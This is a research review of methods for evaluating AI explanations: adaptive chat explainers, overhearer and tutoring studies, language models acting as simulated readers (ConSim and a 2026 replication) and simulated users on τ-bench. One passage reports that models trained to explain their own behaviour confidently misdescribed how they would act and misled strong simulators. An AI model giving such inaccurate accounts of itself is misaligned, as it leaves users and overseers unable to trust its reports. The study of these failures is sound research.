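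The missing test also makes it hard to interpret the spread of scores. Under the adaptive prompt, fewer people had 10 answers right, and more did either better or worse. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the adaptive behaviour helped some people but not others, and that the average does not show this. The spread was larger for all three topics, but the overall difference is small, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points compared with 15.6. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two groups of this size would differ by at least that much nearly half the time by chance.

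Even a clear difference in spread could have several explanations. The monitoring questions might help people who already know something about the topic and confuse those who know nothing, or they might work best for motivated people. Participants who were more motivated at the start did rate the explainer as more co-constructive, but the correlation was weak and involved their opinion of the explainer rather than their test scores. To find out whom adaptation helps, an evaluator would need to measure participants' knowledge beforehand and compare the two prompts separately for those who knew little and those who knew a lot.

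### Fourteen dialogues about confusion

To see whether the model scaffolded, Fichtel and colleagues compared its explanations before and after a participant signalled that they had not understood. One of their measures was the Gunning Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and words. If the model adapted, the index should fall after the signal.

The classifier found a signal of confusion followed by a new explanation in only 14 dialogues. In these, the index fell by an average of 6.8%, with a standard deviation of 30.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 11%, so the analysis cannot show whether the model simplified its explanations.

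By topic, the index fell by 15.0% for sleep and 13.8% for black holes but rose by 37.8% for Quarto. The apparent failure on Quarto may rest on only two dialogues, too few to support a conclusion about how a model explains board games. If the overall figure is an average across dialogues, the percentages are consistent only with two dialogues about Quarto, four about sleep and eight about black holes.

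The analysis also covers only the adaptive prompt, so it cannot show whether the plain model would have simplified just as much. Some simplification might happen anyway, because an explanation that confuses someone is probably harder than usual, and the next one is likely to be easier by chance. Readability also measures only one kind of help, as Fichtel and colleagues acknowledge. A worked example might be the best response to someone confused about a rule of Quarto, even if it takes longer sentences.

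An explainer has little to monitor in a chat window. In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych had one person instruct another in building ten Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the instructor could not see the builder's workspace. Llama received only the messages that participants chose to type, without facial expressions or hesitations that might show confusion. Fichtel and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it also applies to most conversations with language models, including those about AI systems.

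### What a person's own turns add

Among people who talked to the adaptive explainer, those who more often offered their own explanations also tended to understand more. The correlation was weak (Kendall's τ = 0.16). Ignoring ties, in a random pair of participants, the one who explained more also scored higher about 58% of the time. Explaining something in one's own words may aid understanding, as earlier research on learning suggests, but people who already knew more may also have had more to explain. Without a test beforehand, there is no way to tell which accounts for the correlation.

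An experiment can address this more directly by comparing a person who talks to the explainer with someone who only reads or hears the same conversation. Both then take the same test. This matched-transcript control gives both people identical information, so the explainer's choice of facts and examples cannot account for a difference in their scores. Other laboratories can also reuse the recorded conversation, which solves part of the reproducibility problem for the reader's half of the experiment.

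The design has a long history in the psychology of language. In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had one person describe a series of tangrams, abstract figures that are hard to name, so that a partner, the addressee, could arrange them in the right order. A third person, the overhearer, heard the same descriptions and tried to arrange the same figures. Addressees were more accurate than overhearers. Overhearers did better if they had listened from the start than if they joined after the pair had settled on names for the figures.

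An addressee who is unsure which figure the speaker means can ask, and the speaker will usually try again. Once the addressee understands, the speaker moves on, even if the overhearer is still confused. Similarly, a conversational explainer adapts to the person who is typing, so its transcript may suit that person better than other readers. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) later found that speakers addressed a new partner differently depending on that partner's role in the earlier conversation, such as overhearer.

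Overhearers can still benefit from a dialogue. In a tangram experiment by Fox Tree (1999), people who overheard a dialogue matched the figures better than people who overheard a speaker whose listener had to stay silent. The listener may have asked questions the overhearers also had, or those questions may have led the speaker to give better descriptions. Some of the advantage of conversation therefore lies in its words, which a transcript can preserve.

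These experiments measured whether people could follow a description as they heard it. Studies of tutoring are closer to evaluating explanations because they test afterwards what people have learned, and observers do better in them. Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008) filmed students solving physics problems with a tutor, then had other students watch the videos while solving the same problems. Students who watched in pairs learned as much as those who had been tutored. *Why students learn more from dialogue* reports two further studies in which pairs learned more from videos of tutoring than from videos of lectures, and could do as well as the tutored students.

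Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014), in *Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring*, likewise found no significant difference between tutored students and pairs who watched a tutoring dialogue. But their first study had only 50 participants. Even if all 50 had been in those two groups, by the formula above the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be about 13 points on a test like that of Fichtel and colleagues.

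Observers who watched in pairs were also not passive, because they could discuss the video and explain it to each other. A fair test of participation would have them watch alone, with nothing else to do. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, a more recent test of memory for conversations, the overhearers played computer chess while they listened, because people who overhear a conversation are often busy with something else. That is realistic, but a difference between participants and overhearers could then come from divided attention.

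The difficulty of the material may matter more than whether the learner takes part in a dialogue. In *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?*, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) compared tutoring dialogues with less interactive instruction for physics students. Dialogue was reliably better, with large effects, when beginners studied material written for intermediate students, but it was not reliably better than text when the material suited the students' level.

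This may help explain the result of Fichtel and colleagues, who deliberately chose topics that people could grasp without much background. Such topics may leave little for an adaptive explainer to add. Machine concepts could be harder for everyone, so adaptation might help more with them, but no experiment described here has tested that.

### Follow-up questions about image classifiers

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, studied conversations about AI models. Their 120 participants looked at explanations of image classifiers' predictions. Some saw heat maps from the Grad-CAM method, and others saw the output of LIME, which builds a simple model around a single prediction to show which parts of the image mattered.

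In the test, participants saw five images. Three classifiers gave the same answer for each image, and participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. They could tell the classifiers apart only by their explanations. For example, one classifier might have recognised a Siamese cat by its head and body, while another also relied on the background. The researchers picked images where the best classifier had the most sensible explanation, so the right choice was clear to anyone who understood the explanations.

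Half the participants then asked questions about an example explanation in a chat. They believed they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half saw the same page with a timer instead of the chat and read for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Afterwards, everyone took the same test again.

| Explanation | Group | Correct before | Correct after |
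|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

With both methods, the conversation group improved by 12 percentage points more than the reading group, a significant difference. Random guessing would give 33%, so people had understood almost nothing of the LIME explanations at first, and even after the conversation they chose wrongly nearly half the time. The conversation group also reported better understanding and more trust in the explanations. These results are easier to interpret than those of Fichtel and colleagues because a test before the conversation showed that both groups started from nearly the same scores.

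But the groups did not receive the same information. Participants asked mostly about basic machine learning concepts and about what the explanation methods are and how they work, and some asked what the colours in a heat map meant. The reading group spent the same time on a page that may not have answered such questions. Zhang and colleagues had no group that read someone else's conversation, so their experiment cannot show whether people gained from taking part or only from the answers. A good list of frequently asked questions might have helped as much as a conversation. Kruschel and colleagues compared the two in a small study and found no significant difference.

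The expert's replies were also shorter than what a language model typically writes. An average conversation had 27 turns of about 14 tokens each. The entire exchange was therefore under 400 tokens, or around 300 words, which is not much longer than one and a half replies from Fichtel and colleagues' adaptive explainer. The favourable result applies to short answers from a human expert, and a language model would need to be tested separately.

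### Separating conversation, adaptation and participation

The three designs answer different questions:

| Comparison | What differs between the groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A chat against the same page without a chat | Conversation, including any information it adds | Zhang and colleagues |
| An adaptive prompt against a plain prompt | The instruction to adapt, including its effect on how much people talk | Fichtel and colleagues |
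| A person who talks against one who gets the same words | Participation, and how well the words suit each person | Schober and Clark |

An evaluator could combine them to find out where a benefit comes from. Suppose, as an invented example, that people score 65% after reading a standard text, 71% after reading a transcript of someone else's conversation, and 75% after having the conversation themselves. The total benefit of 10 points then divides into two parts:

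75 − 65 = (71 − 65) + (75 − 71) = 6 + 4

The 6 points come from the words in the conversation, and anyone could get them by reading the transcript, but the other 4 depend on taking part in it. Reading a transcript is faster than having the conversation, so all three groups should spend the same amount of time for the comparison to be fair.

Those 4 points could still have two causes. People may learn more because they have to think of questions and put their ideas into words, or because the explainer adapted its words to them. To tell these apart, researchers could give some readers a transcript from a person with a similar score on the first test, and others one from a person with a very different score. If readers learn more from the transcript of someone with a similar score, the fit of the explanation matters. If both groups learn the same amount, the effort of taking part is the more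 likely cause, although two people with the same score may still misunderstand different things.

A fourth group that talks to the model with a plain prompt would also show what the instruction to adapt contributes. Detecting 5-point differences would take 161 people per group, or 644 in total, more than twice as many as Fichtel and colleagues had. Splitting the transcript readers by how similar they are to the original speaker would require even more participants.

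## Language models standing in for readers of explanations

The four-group experiment above would need 644 people. Researchers who want to compare dozens of explanation methods can't recruit enough people, so some give the explanations to language models instead. In automated simulatability, a language model reads an explanation and then predicts what the explained model will do. Such a reader simulator is fast and cheap, but its score can be hard to interpret. When researchers replicated one such test in September 2026, the simulators mostly made the same predictions with explanations as without them.

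### How the test works

The task model is the model that researchers want to explain. It might be a classifier that reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, test explanations of such classifiers in three phases:

1. The simulator receives a description of the task and, in some conditions, a general explanation of the task model, such as which concepts count for or against each occupation.
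2. It receives example biographies with the task model's predictions. In some conditions, an explanation accompanies each prediction.
3. It receives new biographies without explanations and predicts the task model's output for each one.

The third phase leaves out explanations because they could reveal the model's output. For example, an explanation showing that the model relied on the word "dentistry" could let the simulator infer the output without having learned anything about the model in general.

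The simulator's score is its agreement with the task model:

A = (new inputs on which the simulator predicts the task model's output) / (all new inputs)

If the task model mistakes a surgeon for a physician, the simulator has to predict "physician". A simulator can match many outputs without help, so researchers also run the test without explanations and subtract that score:

simulatability gain = A(with explanations) − A(without explanations)

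A simulator that matches 14 of 20 outputs without explanations and 16 with them has a gain of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

Here that is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the simulator's errors. A negative value means the explanations were misleading.

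### From trained agents to ConSim

Early simulated readers were not language models. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a separate machine-learning model, or agent, for each kind of explanation. The agent learned from labelled examples to answer the questions that people would face in a user study. One use case was forward simulation. In another, the agent had to decide whether increasing a feature would increase the model's output. In the third, it had to detect whether someone had filled in missing training data with an average value. For these last two, Chen and colleagues also tested 20 people with each explanation:

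| Question | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would increasing the feature increase the output? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Was the training data faulty? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(The agents' figures are for the largest amount of data they received.)

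The agents correctly identified the explanations that helped people most, and these differed between the two questions. But their accuracy was far higher than people's, and small differences did not carry over. On the first question, SHAP raised the agent's accuracy by 4.6 points, while people did slightly worse with it than without it. An agent's score shows whether an explanation contains the necessary information, and people may still fail to extract it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend agents for choosing which explanations to include in a user study, and not as a replacement for one. (The chess project described below used an AI student in a similar way, to filter concepts before grandmasters saw them.)

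With language models, researchers no longer had to train an agent for every explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier user study comparing counterfactual and causal explanations, using seven language models in place of the human participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, although some matched people more closely than others.

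In ConSim, Poché and colleagues used language models to compare concept-based explanations. These explanations label patterns in a model's internal activity with the words that trigger each pattern most strongly, and indicate how much each pattern counts towards each class. The study compared five mathematical techniques for finding the patterns. Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7.

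Non-negative matrix factorization, which reconstructs the model's activity only by adding concepts, came first overall. Sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that describe each input with only a few concepts at a time, were among the next best. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, but this may be because language models resemble one another. The ConSim paper acknowledges that it has no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

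In ConSim, explanations made no clear difference to the simulator's scores when it could see the names of the classes. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only after they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0".

### The 2026 replication

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed up on that suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Antonin Poché also led the earlier study. They used six datasets of biographies, film reviews, news and short texts expressing emotions, with one task model per dataset. Two datasets have 28 classes, so they selected groups of three, mostly ones the task model tended to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon.

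They extended the test from concepts to two other types of explanation: attributions, which score how much each word contributed to a prediction, and rationales, which are written justifications. For each type they used the method that had ranked highest in a preliminary comparison. These were a sparse autoencoder for concepts, LIME for attributions, and the small language model Qwen3.5-2B for rationales. Because Qwen3.5-2B wrote the rationales instead of the task model, this may have limited how much they could reveal about the task model.

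There were seven prompt conditions:

| Condition | Examples with the task model's predictions | General explanation | Explanation of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | no | no | no |
| B2 | yes | no | no |
| C1 | no | concepts | no |
| C2 | yes | concepts | no |
| C3 | yes | concepts | concepts |
| A | yes | no | word attributions |
| R | yes | no | rationales |

All seven prompts described the task and named the classes. The researchers compared C1 with B1, and C2, C3, A and R with B2, so that only the explanations differed. They repeated these comparisons with four simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

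The broad ranking of concept methods matched ConSim's, with sparse autoencoders near the top and the two older techniques near the bottom. But the explanations made little difference to the scores. With Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, the average for each condition was around 0.64 to 0.68. Concepts generally added between one and three points to the matching baseline, and most of these gains were statistically significant. Attributions helped significantly only with Qwen, and rationales did not help significantly with any of the three. Llama scored lower with every type of explanation than without one, and the drop was significant in four of the five comparisons. It also agreed less with the task models in general, so it may have been too weak a simulator.

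### The shortcut hypothesis

Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators relied mostly on prior knowledge of the classification task. A language model can infer a person's occupation directly from a biography, which is easier than predicting another model's answer. If the simulators took this shortcut, explanations would change their predictions only a little.

The test was supposed to make this shortcut unprofitable. In each set of 40 texts, half were ones that the task model had classified correctly and half were ones it had got wrong. Let a be the simulator's agreement with the task model on the first half, and b its agreement on the second half. Then

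A = (a + b) / 2

A simulator that always gives the true label agrees with every correct output and with none of the errors, so a = 1, b = 0 and A = 0.5. To score 0.7, it needs a + b = 1.4. Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 0.4, so the simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the task model's errors. (The researchers divided the 40 texts at random between examples and test questions, so a single test may not be exactly balanced, but they averaged over many.)

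In condition B1, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, although they received only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the task model's behaviour. They must have independently made many of the same mistakes as the task model. A likely reason is that both models were given the same ambiguous texts. For example, the biography of a physician who performs operations could lead either model to answer "surgeon". A high score can therefore show that two models classify texts alike, even if one has learned nothing about the other.

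The shortcut shows more directly in the IMDB film reviews, where the simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the task model's judgements. With only the class names, every simulator gave the true label more than 90% of the time, but agreement with the task model was just 45% to 53% across the conditions.

The replication contains other evidence for the hypothesis. Any two prompt conditions led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, even when one of them was B1. The content of the concepts also seemed to matter little. For the class "dentist", the sparse autoencoder's main concept consisted of words like "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth". Singular value decomposition instead produced a concept with the words "scholarship", "Ph.D." and "professor", which counted against being a dentist. Yet both methods scored 0.712 on the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

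Explanations helped most on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own judgement is less reliable. Scores generally fell when the researchers told the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where it would disagree.

Poché and colleagues point out that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations. The small but significant gains from concepts suggest that the explanations had some effect. The explanations may also have contained little information that the simulator didn't already have, in which case a low gain would be the correct result. The researchers consider a shared flaw in the test more plausible than separate failures of three types of explanation, but they can't rule out the latter. They also tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, on familiar kinds of task.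 Much stronger models are now available, and they might be better at following the instruction to simulate, but they would also be better at solving the task directly.

### Why hiding the class names failed

ConSim's remedy was to hide the class names. If the possible answers are "Class 0", "Class 1" and "Class 2", the simulator can't pick the right one just by recognising a surgeon's biography. It has to learn what each label stands for from the examples and explanations, and without them it can only guess.

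An explanation can reveal what a label means without revealing anything about how the task model works. Poché and colleagues showed this with a baseline in which every concept is the name of a class. When the class names are visible, the baseline explains the prediction "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon", which is useless, and it scored within 0.002 of giving no explanation. When the names are hidden, the concept reveals that Class 0 means "surgeon", so the simulator can classify the biographies itself and translate its answers into the hidden labels.

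When names were hidden, this baseline beat every real concept method. The average score with the baseline was 0.138 higher than with no explanation and 0.022 higher than with the sparse autoencoder, the best real method. The sparse autoencoder's gain over no explanation was therefore about 0.116, or 84% of the baseline's. Some of that gain may come from real information about the task model, but all of it could come from revealing what the labels mean. Removing class names from the explanations would do little to prevent this, because "teeth" identifies the dentist class almost as well as "dentist" does.

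Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Test the simulator on more of the task model's errors, since these are what set it apart from other models.
- Include a baseline that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results of each.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
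- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from prior knowledge.

The first recommendation makes the shortcut less effective. If errors made up 80% of the test, always giving the true label would score 0.2 instead of 0.5. The result would then be less informative about the model's everyday behaviour, so an evaluator might report scores for errors and correct outputs separately.

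### Comparing types of explanation

Other researchers have used simulation to find out which form of explanation is most informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, studied three language models that answered questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. These are the gains in exactly matching answers over 1,204 pairs of questions:

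| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A whole sentence gives more context than a single word, which may explain the large difference between them. Rewording the evidence more fluently added little. The result for step-by-step reasoning needs more caution, because reasoning about a passage can also help the simulator answer the next question for itself. Hong and Roth checked this by using one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers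 by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026; relevant chapter first published as a conference paper in 2025), compared three ways of highlighting the input to task models that judged whether one text supports or contradicts another. The explanations highlighted single words, pairs of words from the two texts, or pairs of longer phrases. Like Chen and colleagues, Sun trained agents to predict the task model's outputs. Each type of explanation showed the same number of words, since phrases would otherwise have had the advantage of containing more of the text. Pairs of phrases helped the agents most.

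Mayne and colleagues compared language models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two features, and used five other language models as simulators. Self-explanations produced a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. When the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family.

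The self-explanations helped more than an outsider's explanations in all five model families, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But an outsider's explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on that knowledge. Many studies compare explanations only with no explanation, which would not have revealed this. For 5% to 15% of the self-explanations, all five simulators made the wrong prediction.

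The choice of simulator can determine whether an explanation appears to help or harm. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, to evaluate models' explanations before and after the models were trained to explain their behaviour. Before training, the explanations did not help. After training, they helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the models confidently described how they would behave in other situations and were often wrong.

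### The same test with people

A language model is a good stand-in only if the explanations that help it also help people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models. After seeing GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, 28 people predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

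Language models gained far more from explanations, about 15 points on average for a stronger simulator and 30 for a weaker one. The comparison is inexact because these averages also include explanations from two other models. The simulators could also apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often when given an explanation.

On the questions that people had answered, the simulators matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. An evaluator who relied on the simulators would have expected the explanations to help people considerably. Some participants even changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

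### Reading once and taking part in a conversation

Imitating a reader is the simpler half of the problem. A reader simulator reads a finished text and picks from a short list of answers, and the task model's output determines which answer is right. Researchers can give a person the same text and compare the two predictions question by question, as Hong and Roth did. Misreading an explanation changes the simulator's score but not the explanation itself.

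A language model that plays the user in a conversation has to write replies, which can't be checked against an answer key. A person who doesn't understand an explanation might ask about the wrong detail, pretend to follow or give up. If the simulated user already knows the subject and asks a well-informed question instead, the rest of the conversation changes. Its knowledge then affects the explanation as well as the score, because the explainer never gets a misunderstanding to correct. The simulation is also harder to compare with people, because their conversations diverge.

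A reader simulator could still help to evaluate a conversation between a model and a real person. The finished transcript is a fixed text, so a simulator could read it and then predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Comparing these predictions with a label-leakage baseline and with predictions made from a transcript about a different model could show whether the transcript contained useful information about the model, but not whether the person had understood the conversation.

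## Language models standing in for people in whole conversations

A simulated user is a language model that writes the human's turns in a conversation. Developers often test chatbots on simulated users because a conversation costs only a few cents. But simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same requests to a customer-service system. The system succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators. An evaluator who tests a conversational explainer only on simulated users could likewise overestimate how well it works with people.

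### How researchers build a simulated user

A simulated user typically has four components:

- The persona describes whom the model is playing, including what that person knows and how they write.
- The goal is what the person wants from the conversation.
- The hidden information is what the simulated user knows and the assistant has to find out. Without it, the assistant could finish the task without asking anything.
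- The stopping rule determines when the conversation ends.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the simulator as a function π that produces the user's message u at turn t:

uₜ ∼ π(I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

Here I is what the simulated user knows and wants, S is their writing style, and H is the conversation so far. The assistant sees H but not I or S.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulator receives a persona and a secret goal, and plans each message in a private field before writing it. The conversation ends when the simulator signals or after six turns. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) allows ten turns but stops early if the simulator reports twice in a row that it has achieved its goal. If a rule stopped conversations too early, the evaluation would miss how an explainer handles later questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via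 Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) checked its stopping rule by having nine people read finished conversations in the role of the user and judge whether the simulator had stopped where a person would.

Zhou and colleagues point out that simulators both write the user's turns and judge how well the conversation went. A separate model can do the judging. *Enjoy Your Talk* requires the simulator, the judge and the tested model to come from different model families, since a judge may favour text from models in its own family. In the benchmark's main experiments, however, the same Gemini model played the user and judged the result. To check the results, the researchers repeated the judging with a model from another family.

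### Simulated users for an explainer

In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025) proposed this kind of test for explanations of AI systems. Their prototype chatbot explains how a machine-learning system arrived at a definition of a category, such as "Oscar-winning actor", from examples that do and do not belong to it. The chatbot draws on provenance, a record of the data and processing steps behind a result.

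Kalo and colleagues considered it infeasible to test so many kinds of users and systems with people, so they had a language model play six personas, including a data skeptic, a business strategist and a curious citizen. The personas asked questions about ten definitions in three-turn conversations. Another language model then scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Across the personas, average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement.

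These differences between personas are too uncertain to interpret. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with five scores per persona, not ten. With five scores, the largest gap in engagement, 0.8 points, is no bigger than its standard error.

More importantly, none of the seven criteria measures whether the user learned anything. In the published example, the data skeptic asks three precise questions, including one about actors who won an Oscar for something other than acting. The persona never misunderstands an answer, so the explainer has no confusion to detect. Kalo and colleagues say the personas only broadly indicate a role and suggest checking whether the scores correlate with application-grounded measures.

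A more demanding test would give the simulated user a specific misconception. Suppose a model favours flowery language, but the simulated user believes that it favours long answers. The explainer is not told about this belief. After the conversation, the simulated user predicts how the model will rate new answers, and its predictions should improve only if the explainer found and corrected the mistake. For this to work, the simulated user would have to hold the false belief until a good explanation changed it. A language model might instead drop the belief at the first hint, or keep it whatever the explainer writes because the belief is in its prompt.

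### The same tasks with people and simulators

Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent for help with an airline booking or a retail order. The agent can look up and change records but has to follow company policy, and a program checks at the end whether the database is correct. They kept the agent (GPT-5.2) and all 165 tasks the same but replaced the simulated customer with people. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task, which also showed how much people differ from one another.

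To compare simulators with people, they created the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at a time, clarification, and reaction to errors. Each of these is an average over features such as the share of polite messages. If M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the value for people, the score is

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

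GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. This gives a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48, where equal rates would score 100.

The fifth score uses the expected calibration error (ECE), which shows whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two success rates in each group, and average these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. The sixth score, Eval, falls as the simulator's ratings of the conversation move away from people's. The index is then

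USI = (style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | ECE | Eval | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
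| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B (trained to imitate users) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, 16.7 points below people. Communication style accounts for about 7 of those points and ratings for about 4. GPT-4o wrote much less like a person than DeepSeek did, but its calibration error was close to that of people. Ranking simulators by the overall index can therefore reward features that matter little for a given purpose, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting its components separately. For testing an explainer, how a simulator handles clarification and reacts to errors probably matters more than how polite it is.

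The simulators behaved differently from people. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People typically started with a vague request, while simulators often gave their name, email address and order number at once. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. Simulators also used less accusatory language and were more likely to politely suggest another approach.

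*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) also found that simulators pace information differently from real users. GPT-5 tried to reconstruct the last user message in 998 real conversations. A judge model rated the real message as more typical of a user in 63.2% of cases and the reconstruction in 11.8%, and the messages differed most in their pacing.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode". This would be a particular problem for testing an adaptive explainer. If a simulated user states exactly what they do and don't know, an explainer that cannot monitor the user's understanding may score as well as one that can.

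Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 scored its human-likeness 1.11 points higher, over half the range of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. The benchmark's scoring program is no substitute for people's judgement either. Of the conversations it marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. Some participants may have found a valid solution that the program did not recognise, while others may have wrongly believed that the agent had made the right change.

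Better prompts and more capable models do not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how simulators differ from people, some features improved, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. The four models trained to imitate users or humanlike behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The human benchmark has limits too. The participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, and they were playing customers rather than solving their own problems. Someone with a real cancelled flight might be even less patient.

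### Different simulators and different people

The choice of simulator alone can change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench with four simulators. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake this 9-point gap for progress in the agent.

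Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks for these participants, three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in the agent's five earlier runs with a simulated user. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with the American participants.

Those averages are close only because larger errors cancelled out. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users. The calibration error was 15.1 points.

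Part of that error probably arises because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and would then probably do better in a repeat with the same simulator. A fairer comparison would sort the tasks with one set of runs and measure success with another.

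This cannot explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. An explainer that does well with simulated users may therefore serve some groups much worse than others.

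### More favourable evidence from tutoring and writing

Dou and colleagues found that language models simulating users can rank assistants in roughly the same order as people do. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models as assistants for help with a maths problem or a document. The people rated the assistants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations and rated the assistants.

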